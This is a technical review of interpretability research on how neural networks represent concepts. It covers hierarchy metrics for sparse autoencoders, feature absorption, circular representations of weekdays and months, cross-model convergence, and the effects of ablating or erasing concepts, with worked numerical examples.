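Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove the general result that a group of neurons can separate a concept only if no other example lies within the smallest convex region that contains the concept. If another example does lie there, adding neurons doesn't help. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to keep concepts apart than a line does. But the theorem only gives the condition under which suitable neurons could exist, and training may not find them.

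### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) lists seven requirements for a hierarchy of features and gives a metric for each.

| Requirement | Metric |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Average similarity of the images that activate a feature |
| Hierarchical abstractness | Share of pairs where the parent's images are more varied than the child's |
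| Sibling similarity | Average similarity between children of the same parent |
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is active |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | How often at least one child is active when the parent is active |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child when at least one child is active |

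The last four depend on how the features behave on particular images. Suppose "tennis" has only one child, "tennis racket", and the features have these activations on five images:

| Image | Tennis | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |

The racket feature is active on four images and the tennis feature is active on three of these, so activation implication is 0.75. Both are active on the first three images, and tennis is at least as strong on two of them, so activation dominance is 0.67. Tennis is active on four images, three of which also activate the racket feature, so frequent refinement is 0.75. These three scores look reasonable, but the conditional correlation is −1 because, on the four images that activate the racket feature, the parent (tennis) gets weaker as the child (racket) gets stronger.

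The researchers don't expect every image to satisfy every requirement. A network may detect a racket with more confidence than it classifies the racket as one for tennis rather than squash. A parent may also appear without a child because no feature exists for the relevant detail.

### Hierarchies in six sparse autoencoders

Grandien and colleagues applied these metrics to six kinds of sparse autoencoder, which they trained on representations of images from three networks. Most sparse autoencoders don't come with a hierarchy, so the researchers constructed one. They made one feature the parent of another if it was active at least 90% of the time when the other was, giving more weight to images that activated the child strongly. They then removed very small groups and features with too many children.

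These are the results for representations from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Each autoencoder had about 6,140 features. Level 1 is the most general.

| Autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Parents with children | Features at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (TopK) | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Separate penalties for groups of features (EWG-SAE) | 974 | 168 | 3 |
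| Nested sets of features (ArchMSAE) | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Nested limits on active features (ActMSAE) | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Hierarchy built in (H-SAE) | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Step-by-step reconstruction (MP-SAE) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About a third of the standard autoencoder's features were already in a hierarchy. Parents were usually more general than their children, and siblings were similar. But children were rarely active alongside their parents, and the strengths of parents and children did not match well.

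ActMSAE was the only one with many features below the second level. In one group, "birds" included chickens, which it divided further into roosters, hens and eggs. The group also included angels, presumably because of their wings. Another parent, "pool", combined swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which look different but share a word in CLIP's captions. Some of the extra depth may also be repetition, since about 1,700 ActMSAE features overlapped with their closest sibling on more than half of the images that activated either one.

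H-SAE shows that features can have a neat structure without forming a meaningful hierarchy. Its design makes child features active together with their parents, so it did well on that requirement. But the parents were typically more specific than the children, and many children had no recognisable meaning.

To check the metrics, Grandien and colleagues applied three of them to the categories of ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had organised into a hierarchy. The parent was more general than the child in 94% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance, so the measure of abstractness seems to work. Activation implication is less informative in these experiments because the researchers used nearly the same quantity to decide which features were parents, so a high score is largely a result of how they built the hierarchy. When they used a different method, the score was much lower.

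All three networks processed images, so the results may not carry over to text. The seven metrics also involve no interventions, so they can show that features form a sensible hierarchy, but not that the network relies on it.

### Feature absorption

Image 5 in the tennis example, where the racket feature is active but the tennis feature is not, illustrates feature absorption, a problem Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. In language models, for instance, a feature for words that begin with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead.

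Training encourages this because a sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the network's activations with as few active features as possible. Suppose the direction for tennis is (1, 0) and the extra detail of a racket is (0, 1), so a photograph of a tennis racket produces (1, 1). An autoencoder with separate features for tennis and the racket detail needs both to reconstruct (1, 1). But if its racket feature is (1, 1), it can reconstruct the activation with that feature alone and leave the tennis feature inactive.

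The autoencoder then has a feature that looks like "tennis" but means "tennis without a racket". If 30 out of 100 tennis photographs show rackets, the feature's sensitivity is at most 70%, though its specificity may be perfect. Someone who looked only at the images that activated the feature would never notice the missing ones. A researcher who turned it off to see which answers depend on tennis would also miss the part the racket feature had absorbed.

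Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child strengthens, as in images 1 to 3. An assessor who only records whether features are active would miss this. Autoencoders with nested features or limits reduced the original form of absorption but still showed the soft form. The average conditional correlation was above zero for every autoencoder, but each had many groups where the correlation was negative. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent activations might be more useful, since the pressure to use few features causes much of the problem.

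Absorption also complicates negative results. Even if a feature for tennis does not activate on a photograph of a racket, the network may still represent tennis. In the example above, the network's activations were (1, 1), which includes the full tennis direction. The autoencoder broke the parent-child relation when it divided those activations into features. Before concluding that a network lacks a hierarchy, an assessor should train a probe for the parent and test it on examples of the child.

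### Hierarchies that designers build in

Designers can also build a tree of concepts into a system. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, describe a model in which people label only the most general concepts and an autoencoder finds more specific ones beneath them. In a dataset of kitchen scenes, the autoencoder searched for ingredients, such as apples, and then for varieties, such as red apples. It allows a variety to be active only when its ingredient is.

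The researchers compared the concepts the system discovered with a list prepared in advance. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted only discovered concepts that matched something on the list with a score above 0.7. But they found matches for most of the varieties on the list, which is a good result for a system that had no labels at that level.

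The designers built in the rule that a red apple implies an apple, so, as with other built-in concepts, the system did not discover it. Correcting the concepts it did discover is more informative. When Hill and colleagues replaced the model's predictions for these concepts with the right values, its accuracy on the final task often improved, which suggests that it was using the concepts as intended. For some concepts, though, the correction made no difference or lowered accuracy.

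## Measuring clusters and the shape of representations

The measures of hierarchy compare one parent feature with one child at a time. Researchers also look at how a network arranges all the instances of a concept. For example, its representations of the seven days of the week might lie in a circle, with Sunday between Saturday and Monday. This arrangement matches the order of the days, but it may not be enough to show that the network understands the week.

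### Four choices before measuring

A representation can have thousands of dimensions, so nobody can look at its shape directly. An assessor first has to make four choices, and each can change the result.

1. **Layer.** Early layers mostly reflect the words in the input and late layers mostly reflect the coming output, so the same concept can have a different shape in each. In a language model, the assessor also has to choose a position in the text, such as the word "Monday" or the end of the sentence.
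2. **Distance.** Ordinary straight-line distance depends on how long the vectors are, while cosine distance depends only on their direction.
3. **Sample of inputs.** Averaging over many sentences gives one tidy point for each day. Individual sentences give a cloud of points, which may overlap with the clouds for other days.
4. **Reference structure.** The assessor should decide beforehand what the shape ought to match, such as a circle for weekdays, a line for years or separate groups for kinds of animal. With thousands of dimensions to choose from, a search with no fixed target will usually find some neat pattern.

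*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), a typical case, uses five evenly spaced layers, the last position of each prompt, straight-line distance and 250 prompts per condition. It then repeats the calculation on 64 overlapping subsets of 160 prompts, which shows how much the result depends on the sample.

### Comparing clusters with human categories

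A cluster is a group of representations that lie closer to each other than to the rest. One simple way to find clusters is to link every pair of representations whose distance is below some threshold and count each connected group as a cluster.

To compare the clusters with a concept, an assessor can check every pair of items and ask whether both groupings treat it the same way. Suppose people put robins with penguins and bats with dogs, while a model puts robins with bats and penguins with dogs. There are six pairs, and the groupings agree on only two of them (robin and dog, penguin and bat), which both keep apart. That is an agreement of 0.33. Dividing the four animals into two pairs at random would give 0.56 on average, so the corrected score is

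(0.33 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56) = −0.5,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model may have grouped the animals by whether they fly, which is a sensible category but not the one the assessor was testing.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares language models' representations with human categories from classic psychology experiments. The models' clusters broadly agreed with the human categories, but the models were poor at finer distinctions, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The paper also measures a trade-off between compression and meaning. Someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids", which is shorter but keeps what matters. By these measures, the models compressed their categories more than people did.

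The extra detail in people's categories may be worth the loss of compactness, because people use categories to decide what to do and to talk to each other. The researchers describe their measures as a proxy that does not capture every aspect of human abstraction.

### Counting pieces and loops

Some concepts have an order that clusters can't capture, such as the cycle of the week. Topology, the study of properties that stretching and bending don't change, can describe this kind of order. The Betti numbers of a shape count its separate pieces (β₀), loops (β₁) and enclosed hollows (β₂). *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives the Betti numbers as (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for the surface of a doughnut.

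Seven representations are seven separate points, so their Betti numbers are (7, 0, 0) however they are arranged. To capture the arrangement, persistent homology joins points within a gradually increasing distance of each other and records when each piece or loop appears and disappears. The usual version, the Vietoris-Rips construction, draws a line between any two points no further apart than the current distance and fills in a triangle as soon as all three of its sides exist.

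Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. The straight-line distance between days k steps apart is 2 sin(πk/7), which is 0.868 for one step, 1.564 for two and 1.950 for three.

| Joining distance | Pieces (β₀) | Loops (β₁) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.868 | 7 | 0 | No two days are joined |
| 0.868 to 1.564 | 1 | 1 | Each day joins its neighbours, which makes a ring |
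| 1.564 to 1.950 | 1 | 1 | Triangles fill in around the edge but leave the centre open |
| 1.950 and above | 1 | 0 | Every day joins every other, and the loop fills in |

The loop lasts until 1.950 because a triangle around the centre divides the seven steps into three gaps, and at least one gap must be three steps or more.

Researchers treat this long interval as signal because the joining distance has to more than double before the loop disappears. Loops that arise by accident usually last for a much shorter interval. For example, if four scattered points happen to form a square with sides of 0.5, they make a loop at 0.5 that fills in at 0.707, the length of the diagonal. A noisy set of points typically produces many short intervals and no long one. The layers in *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) had only a few short-lived loops, so they offer little evidence of a circle.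 To judge whether an interval is long enough, an assessor can run the same calculation on randomly placed points and see how often they produce a loop that lasts as long.

Even a long interval doesn't show that the days are in calendar order. The calculation ignores labels, so the result would be the same if the order round the circle began Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday. Seven items can go round a circle in 360 orders, ignoring direction, and only one is the calendar's. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, therefore checked that the shortest route through their seven average representations visited the days in the right order.

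The choice of distance can also change what an assessor finds from a small sample of points. If one axis of the circle becomes three times as long, the result is an ellipse, which is still a loop and so has the same topology. But for the same seven points, the single long interval becomes two short ones, from 2.106 to 2.475 and from 2.545 to 3.087.

### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in real language models. They grouped sparse autoencoder features by similarity and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles. The circles were usually clearest on the second and third main axes of variation.

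They then gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", with these results:

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 had the circles but did no better than guessing, so a model's representations can have the right shape even when the model lacks the expected ability.

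For the other two models, Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affected the answer. They trained a probe to find each day's position on the circle, then moved the representation of "Monday" to another day's position, for example Friday's. They also replaced the rest of the activation at that word with its average over all the questions, so that no other information about Monday could affect the answer. The answer to "Two days from Monday is" should then change from Wednesday to Sunday. In the early layers, this intervention shifted the models' preferences almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

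This is good evidence that the models read the day from the circle. It doesn't show that they use the circle to do the addition, because the intervention changed only the input.

### How a model adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as it would ordinary numbers. Asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. One might expect a model that represents the months as a circle to move halfway round it instead.

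The main evidence comes from swapping states between tasks. When the researchers took the state that represents the sum in "6 + 8 =" and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Conversely, the state from "six months after August" made the model complete an ordinary addition with 14. These states also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September, so they held a number and not a month. The swaps worked more than 60% of the time, counting cases where the model added 100 to the expected number. At the layer where the model combined the two inputs, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer.

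The model's mistakes fit this explanation. Most of its errors on additions of up to a year came from questions that crossed the end of the year. On a circle, which has no beginning or end, going from December to February should be as easy as going from March to May. When the model got longer additions wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had often worked out the right sum (30) but failed to convert it to a month.

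Like Engels and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues found a circle at the word for the month. The two studies are compatible if the model uses the circle to identify the month and a separate mechanism to add. An assessor who saw only the circle would probably have guessed wrong about how the model adds.

### Whether anything lies between the days

A circle also suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday may represent times, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" moved the representation towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along such curves match distances in the model's behaviour.

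Gupta and colleagues tested the idea again in Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. When they moved the representation steadily round the circle at an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The output changed smoothly only when they intervened at layers near the output, where a mixture of two days can turn fairly directly into a mixture of two answers.

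They also found little sign that the model places anything in the gaps:

- Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", had a similar effect.
- Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a different direction, off the circle, changed it by one to two hours.
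- A sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the representation towards the centre of the circle, not along the edge between the two days.

This seems convincing for weekdays, but weekdays are discrete, and colours or temperatures might give a different result. It also shows a limit of persistent homology. The long interval in the weekday example came from lines that the construction drew between seven points, and the network need not have any representations along those lines.

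### Shapes that form while a model reads

The circles for weekdays come from training, but a model's representations can also take on a new shape while it reads a prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on an invented grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by moving repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour. The model never saw the grid, but to do well it had to predict a grid neighbour of the last word.

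To measure how well the representations matched the grid, the researchers used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of neighbouring words,

where hᵢ is the average representation of word i. Suppose apple, bird and car lie in a row and have positions 0, 3 and 1 on a line. The energy is 3² + 2² = 13. If they move to 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 1² + 1² = 2. The energy would also be 0 if all the words had the same representation, so the researchers checked that the words stayed distinct.

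With enough text, the words' representations formed a recognisable grid. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model reorganises its representations to fit the grid and that this allows it to perform the task.

In another experiment, researchers arranged the days of the week in a ring in the wrong order. The usual calendar circle remained on the first two main axes of the model's representations, and the new ring appeared on the third and fourth. Given enough text, the model still followed the new order in its answers. An assessor who plotted only the first two axes would have seen the usual calendar order and missed the ring that matched the task.

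### A simpler explanation for the grid

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a reply published in ICLR Blogposts, argues that the model does not need the grid. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, the model can predict "bird" when it sees "apple" again. This always gives a valid answer, because the walk only moves between neighbours. The model does this with two kinds of attention head, components that copy information from one position in a text to another. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the word after it, and induction heads use this to find what followed the current word earlier in the list.

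| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

The second-to-last row matters most, because in that row the grid survived after the model had lost more than half of its accuracy. The grid is therefore not enough to perform the task, at least without the induction heads.

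Previous-token heads may also produce the grid as a side effect. They mix into each word's representation some of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Over a long list, the average representation of "apple" therefore contains a little of every word next to it. The reply tested this by taking 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round of mixing produced a clear grid. Mixing doesn't explain why the model's grid appears only after a lot of text, since these heads are active from the start. But the test shows that a shape can match a hidden structure very well without the model having worked that structure out.

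*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models often cannot flexibly use the representations they form in context. We would expect this if the shape of those representations were mostly a by-product.

### Whether different models arrive at the same representations

Another approach is to compare the representations of different models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as models become larger, they represent inputs in increasingly similar ways, even when some are trained on images and others on text. The researchers suggest that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

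Researchers measure this kind of similarity locally or globally. A common local measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN), uses captioned photographs. For each photograph, the researcher finds the k most similar photographs according to a vision model, then the k captions most similar to its caption according to a language model.

mKNN = average number of pairs found by both models ÷ k.

If k is 10 and the models share three neighbours on average, the score is 0.3. With n pairs, unrelated models would score k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

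A global measure compares the similarities between all the inputs. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y hold the two models' representations, one row per input, after subtracting the average, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of representations differ only by a rotation or a change of scale.

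*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. First, greater width can raise the score by itself. If X and Y contain only independent random numbers, with d dimensions and n inputs, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). For 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 with 100 dimensions and 0.80 with 4,000. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

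To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing between photographs and captions many times and recalculate the score, including the search for the best layers. This shows what the measure would give if the models had nothing in common. They set a threshold τ that few shuffled scores exceed, give any score s below it a 0, and rescale the rest so that a perfect score is still 1:

calibrated score = (s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ).

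A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

After this correction, most of the global convergence disappeared. Models still tended to place the same inputs near each other, but not at similar distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the weaker hypothesis that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

Other work from 2026 complicates both conclusions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting for the best match over layers can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. Local agreement depends on the sample. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with about a million image-text pairs instead of 1,024, and found a much weaker tendency for better language models to agree more with vision models. In a small sample, the nearest neighbour of a dog photograph may be any other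 dog, but in a large one, agreement depends on much finer details. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Vision and language models still agreed much less with each other than with models of their own kind.

There is fairly good evidence that models share some local structure, but even complete convergence would only show that they agree with each other, and they could agree because they learned the same errors. On Freeborn's account, a system that understands something needs an internal model connected to the thing itself by stable links, which he calls bridge principles. Agreement between a vision model and a language model is better evidence of such links than agreement between two language models, because photographs and text are less likely to contain the same errors. This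 evidence is still indirect, since people choose what to photograph and write the captions.

### Circles from word counts

A simple count of which words occur together can also produce a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the score

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) ÷ ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of each word. The score is 0 if the words occur together only as often as chance would predict. For months, it depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February have about the same score as June and July.

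The four seasons show why this gives a circle. Suppose a season scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0 with the opposite one. The average is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A simple word-embedding model gives each word a vector so that the dot products between vectors match these adjusted scores. Four vectors of length about 0.71 match them if neighbouring seasons are at right angles and opposite seasons point in opposite directions, which puts winter, spring, summer and autumn in order around a circle.

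Karkada and colleagues proved a general version of this result, and its predictions closely matched both simple word embeddings and the representations in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) used only a 12-by-12 table of how often the months occur near each other in 17 million words of Wikipedia, and the months already formed a circle along the table's two main axes. (The researchers first had to remove most uses of "may", since it is usually a verb.) *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found that clusters of related words can arise similarly when a small network compresses lists of words that occur together in internet text.

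The circle still reflects something real about the year, which the model learned from text. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, the circle remained in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words that also vary with the time of year, as "snow" presumably does. But a table of word counts also reflects this pattern, and few people would say that the table understands the calendar.

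An assessor can use such a table as a baseline, just as an untrained network is a baseline for a probe. If simple word counts from the same text produce the same clusters or loops, the shape adds little to the case for understanding. The evidence then has to come from how the system uses the shape, as in the experiments that moved Monday to Friday's position.

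## Deleting a concept and observing what changes

Deleting a concept tests what a network uses it for more directly than examining how the network arranges its concepts. A network can arrange the weekdays in a circle, for example, without using the circle to answer questions. If a researcher deletes the concept "sister" and the network then fails on questions about aunts as well as sisters, its concept of an aunt probably depended on its concept of a sister. If it can still answer the questions about aunts, it may have a way of doing so that doesn't use "sister".

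Researchers can make three different observations after a deletion:

- The immediate loss is the drop in performance before any further training. Its pattern across tasks suggests which other concepts depend on the deleted one.
- Self-repair is compensation by the remaining components, also before further training. It may mean that the network has a second route to the same answer.
- Reorganisation is a change in where or how the network represents the concept after researchers have trained it again. It may show which remaining parts were close enough to the concept to take it over.

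Self-repair happens as soon as the damaged network processes an input, so the immediate loss is what remains after self-repair has reduced it.

### Predicting the damage

The rules in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* can be used to predict which concepts a deletion should affect. In that theory, the closure of a set of concepts is everything a mind can reach from them by its rules. Suppose a mind starts with a and b and has three rules:

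{a, b} → c, {c} → d, {b} → d.

For example, *a* could be "parent", *b* "sister", *c* "aunt" and *d* "female relative". The mind needs both "parent" and "sister" to reach "aunt", but it can reach "female relative" from either "aunt" or "sister". The closure of {*a*, *b*} is {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}. Deleting *a* leaves {*b*}, whose closure is {*b*, *d*}, so the mind loses "aunt" but keeps "female relative".

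| Deleted concept | Still reachable | Also lost |
|---|---|---|
| a (parent) | b, d | c |
| b (sister) | a | c, d |
| c (aunt) | a, b, d | nothing |

The last row holds only if the deletion also blocks the rule for c, since the mind could otherwise derive c again from a and b. The row also shows a weakness of deleting one concept at a time. "Aunt" leads to "female relative", but deleting "aunt" does no further damage because "sister" still leads to it.

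This prediction is an extrapolation, like any use of the theory for deletion. The theory separates what a mind has acquired from what it could derive. A mind that has acquired "aunt" might keep it after losing "parent", as a person can remember a theorem after forgetting the proof. The prediction therefore holds only if the network works out c from a and b each time it uses c. If c survives the deletion of a, the network may have stored c separately.

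The damage can also differ between two minds that end up with the same concepts. In an example from the paper, both start with counting and reach addition, spatial arrays and multiplication, but one reaches arrays through addition and the other reaches addition through arrays. By the same reasoning, if addition were deleted, the first mind would lose both arrays and multiplication, but the second would lose only multiplication.

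### Ways to delete a concept

Pruning sets the weights of chosen neurons to zero. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ranked neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, then pruned the top half. Pruning is simple, but most neurons respond to several concepts, so it usually removes more than the researcher intended.

Erasing a direction is more precise. If u is a direction of length 1 that corresponds to the concept, the new activations are

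x′ = x − (x · u)u.

Erasing the direction u = (1, 0) from the representation x = (3, 2) leaves (0, 2). Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021. In this method, researchers train a linear probe for a property, erase the direction it uses, and repeat until no linear probe can find the property. They then check whether the model has become worse at predicting words. LEACE, published by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, does the erasure in one step. It makes the average representation the same for examples with and without the concept, so that no linear probe can detect the concept, and it changes the representations as little as possible.

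A concept can survive linear erasure if the network stores it non-linearly. For example, linearly erasing disc colour from the Othello network would remove very little, because a linear probe could hardly find colour there.

A third option is to edit a fact and check its consequences. Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it places the Golden Gate Bridge in Portland, Oregon. The model should now say the bridge is in Oregon, but still say it is red and in the United States. RippleEdits, a benchmark that Roi Cohen and colleagues released in 2023, tests 5,000 edits this way. Editing methods often changed the fact without consistently changing the facts that followed from it, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. These failures are hard to interpret because the model may not connect the facts, or the edit may have changed the wording of one answer without changing whatever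 the model uses for the others.

### What to put in the concept's place

Deleting activity in a running network means replacing it with some other value, usually zero, an average, or the value from an unrelated input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that these can remove very different amounts of a signal. They studied language models that judged statements true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that was otherwise the same. They then put every possible replacement value v for a neuron on one scale:

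λ = (v − m) ÷ h,

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements and h is half the difference between them, taken as the current statement's activation minus the other's. At λ = 1 the neuron behaves normally, at 0 it carries no information about which statement the model has read, and at −1 it behaves as if the model had read the other one.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that m = 3 and h = 2. Setting the activation to zero while the model processes the true statement gives λ = −1.5. This deletes the signal and also pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement would. Replacing the activation with an average value of 3.4 instead gives λ = 0.2, which leaves a little of the signal in place.

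No replacement value is best in every case. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, advise against zeros because they can greatly change the overall size of a model's activations. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that average values did more damage than zeros in the image networks they tested.

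Setting a concept to zero can also be the wrong way to delete it in a system with an explicit concept graph. The model in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) learned, among other rules, that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only one digit. Setting "three" to zero in such a model would mark the digit as not a three, making the other digits more likely, but would not remove the concept of three. The paper's interventions correct the values of concepts, starting with those that others depend on, so they test whether the graph passes information along, not what happens when a concept is missing.

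### How much of the loss is due to the concept

Any large deletion is likely to do some damage, so researchers compare the deletion of a concept with a random deletion of the same size. Here is an invented example, with accuracy on questions that require the concept:

| State of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 |
| After deleting the concept | 0.60 |
| After a random deletion of equal size | 0.88 |
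| After deleting the concept and retraining | 0.90 |

specific loss = accuracy after random deletion − accuracy after concept deletion = 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28.

Deleting the concept lowered accuracy by 0.32, but the random deletion also lowered it by 0.04. The assessor should also test questions that don't require the concept. If accuracy on those questions fell by a similar amount, deleting the concept removed something more general.

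The result depends on what counts as "equal size". In a careful version of this control, *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) ablated features for letters in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and compared each ablation with two others that changed the activations by exactly the same distance on each prompt. One used a random direction and the other used the feature for an unrelated letter. The second control is probably harder to pass, because a network is likely to use a feature for another letter but may not use most random directions.

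A weak control can make a concept look more important than it is. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) compares intervening on concepts chosen from a graph with intervening on random ones. The chosen concepts had much larger effects on later activity. The random ones had effects close to zero because, according to the paper, they had few outgoing links. A fairer comparison would use random concepts with as many outgoing links as the chosen ones.

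The damage from a random deletion also depends on how the network learned. Morcos and colleagues trained some image networks on correct labels and others on partly shuffled labels, which forced those networks to memorise. When they switched off more and more units in random order, the networks that had memorised lost accuracy faster. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on correct labels, the five that generalised best also lost accuracy more slowly than the five that generalised worst. They suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something the network relies on.

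In the invented example, the accuracy of a network that had memorised its answers might fall to 0.65 after a random deletion, which would reduce the specific loss to 0.05. But robustness to deletion is only weak evidence of generalisation. Some networks are trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a memorising network can become robust to this by storing copies of what it memorised. In the experiments, the accuracy of such networks held steady until the share of deleted units exceeded the share switched off by dropout, and then it fell quickly.

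Morcos and colleagues also tested whether the units that respond most selectively to one class of image are the most important. They used

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is a unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for the others. A unit with averages of 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. Selectivity was a poor guide to the damage from deleting a unit, and in one set of networks the more selective units mattered less (a correlation of −0.43). This is a good reason not to infer importance from a feature that responds neatly to one concept. But the researchers measured damage over all classes together, and a unit needed only for cats would hardly affect the average on a dataset with a thousand classes.

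### Repair without training

Even a well-controlled deletion can underestimate a component's role, because the rest of the network may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer they compared two effects on the score that the model gives its preferred next word:

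- the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the score;
- the total effect, which is how much the score changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let all the later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of a deletion was smaller than its direct effect, even though a deletion can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated attention in layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late layers normally lower the score of the preferred word, and these lowered it less. In the middle of the network, such changes made up for about 70% of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, so training with missing parts does not explain the result.

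Rushing and Nanda measured the same thing for single attention heads:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect.

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

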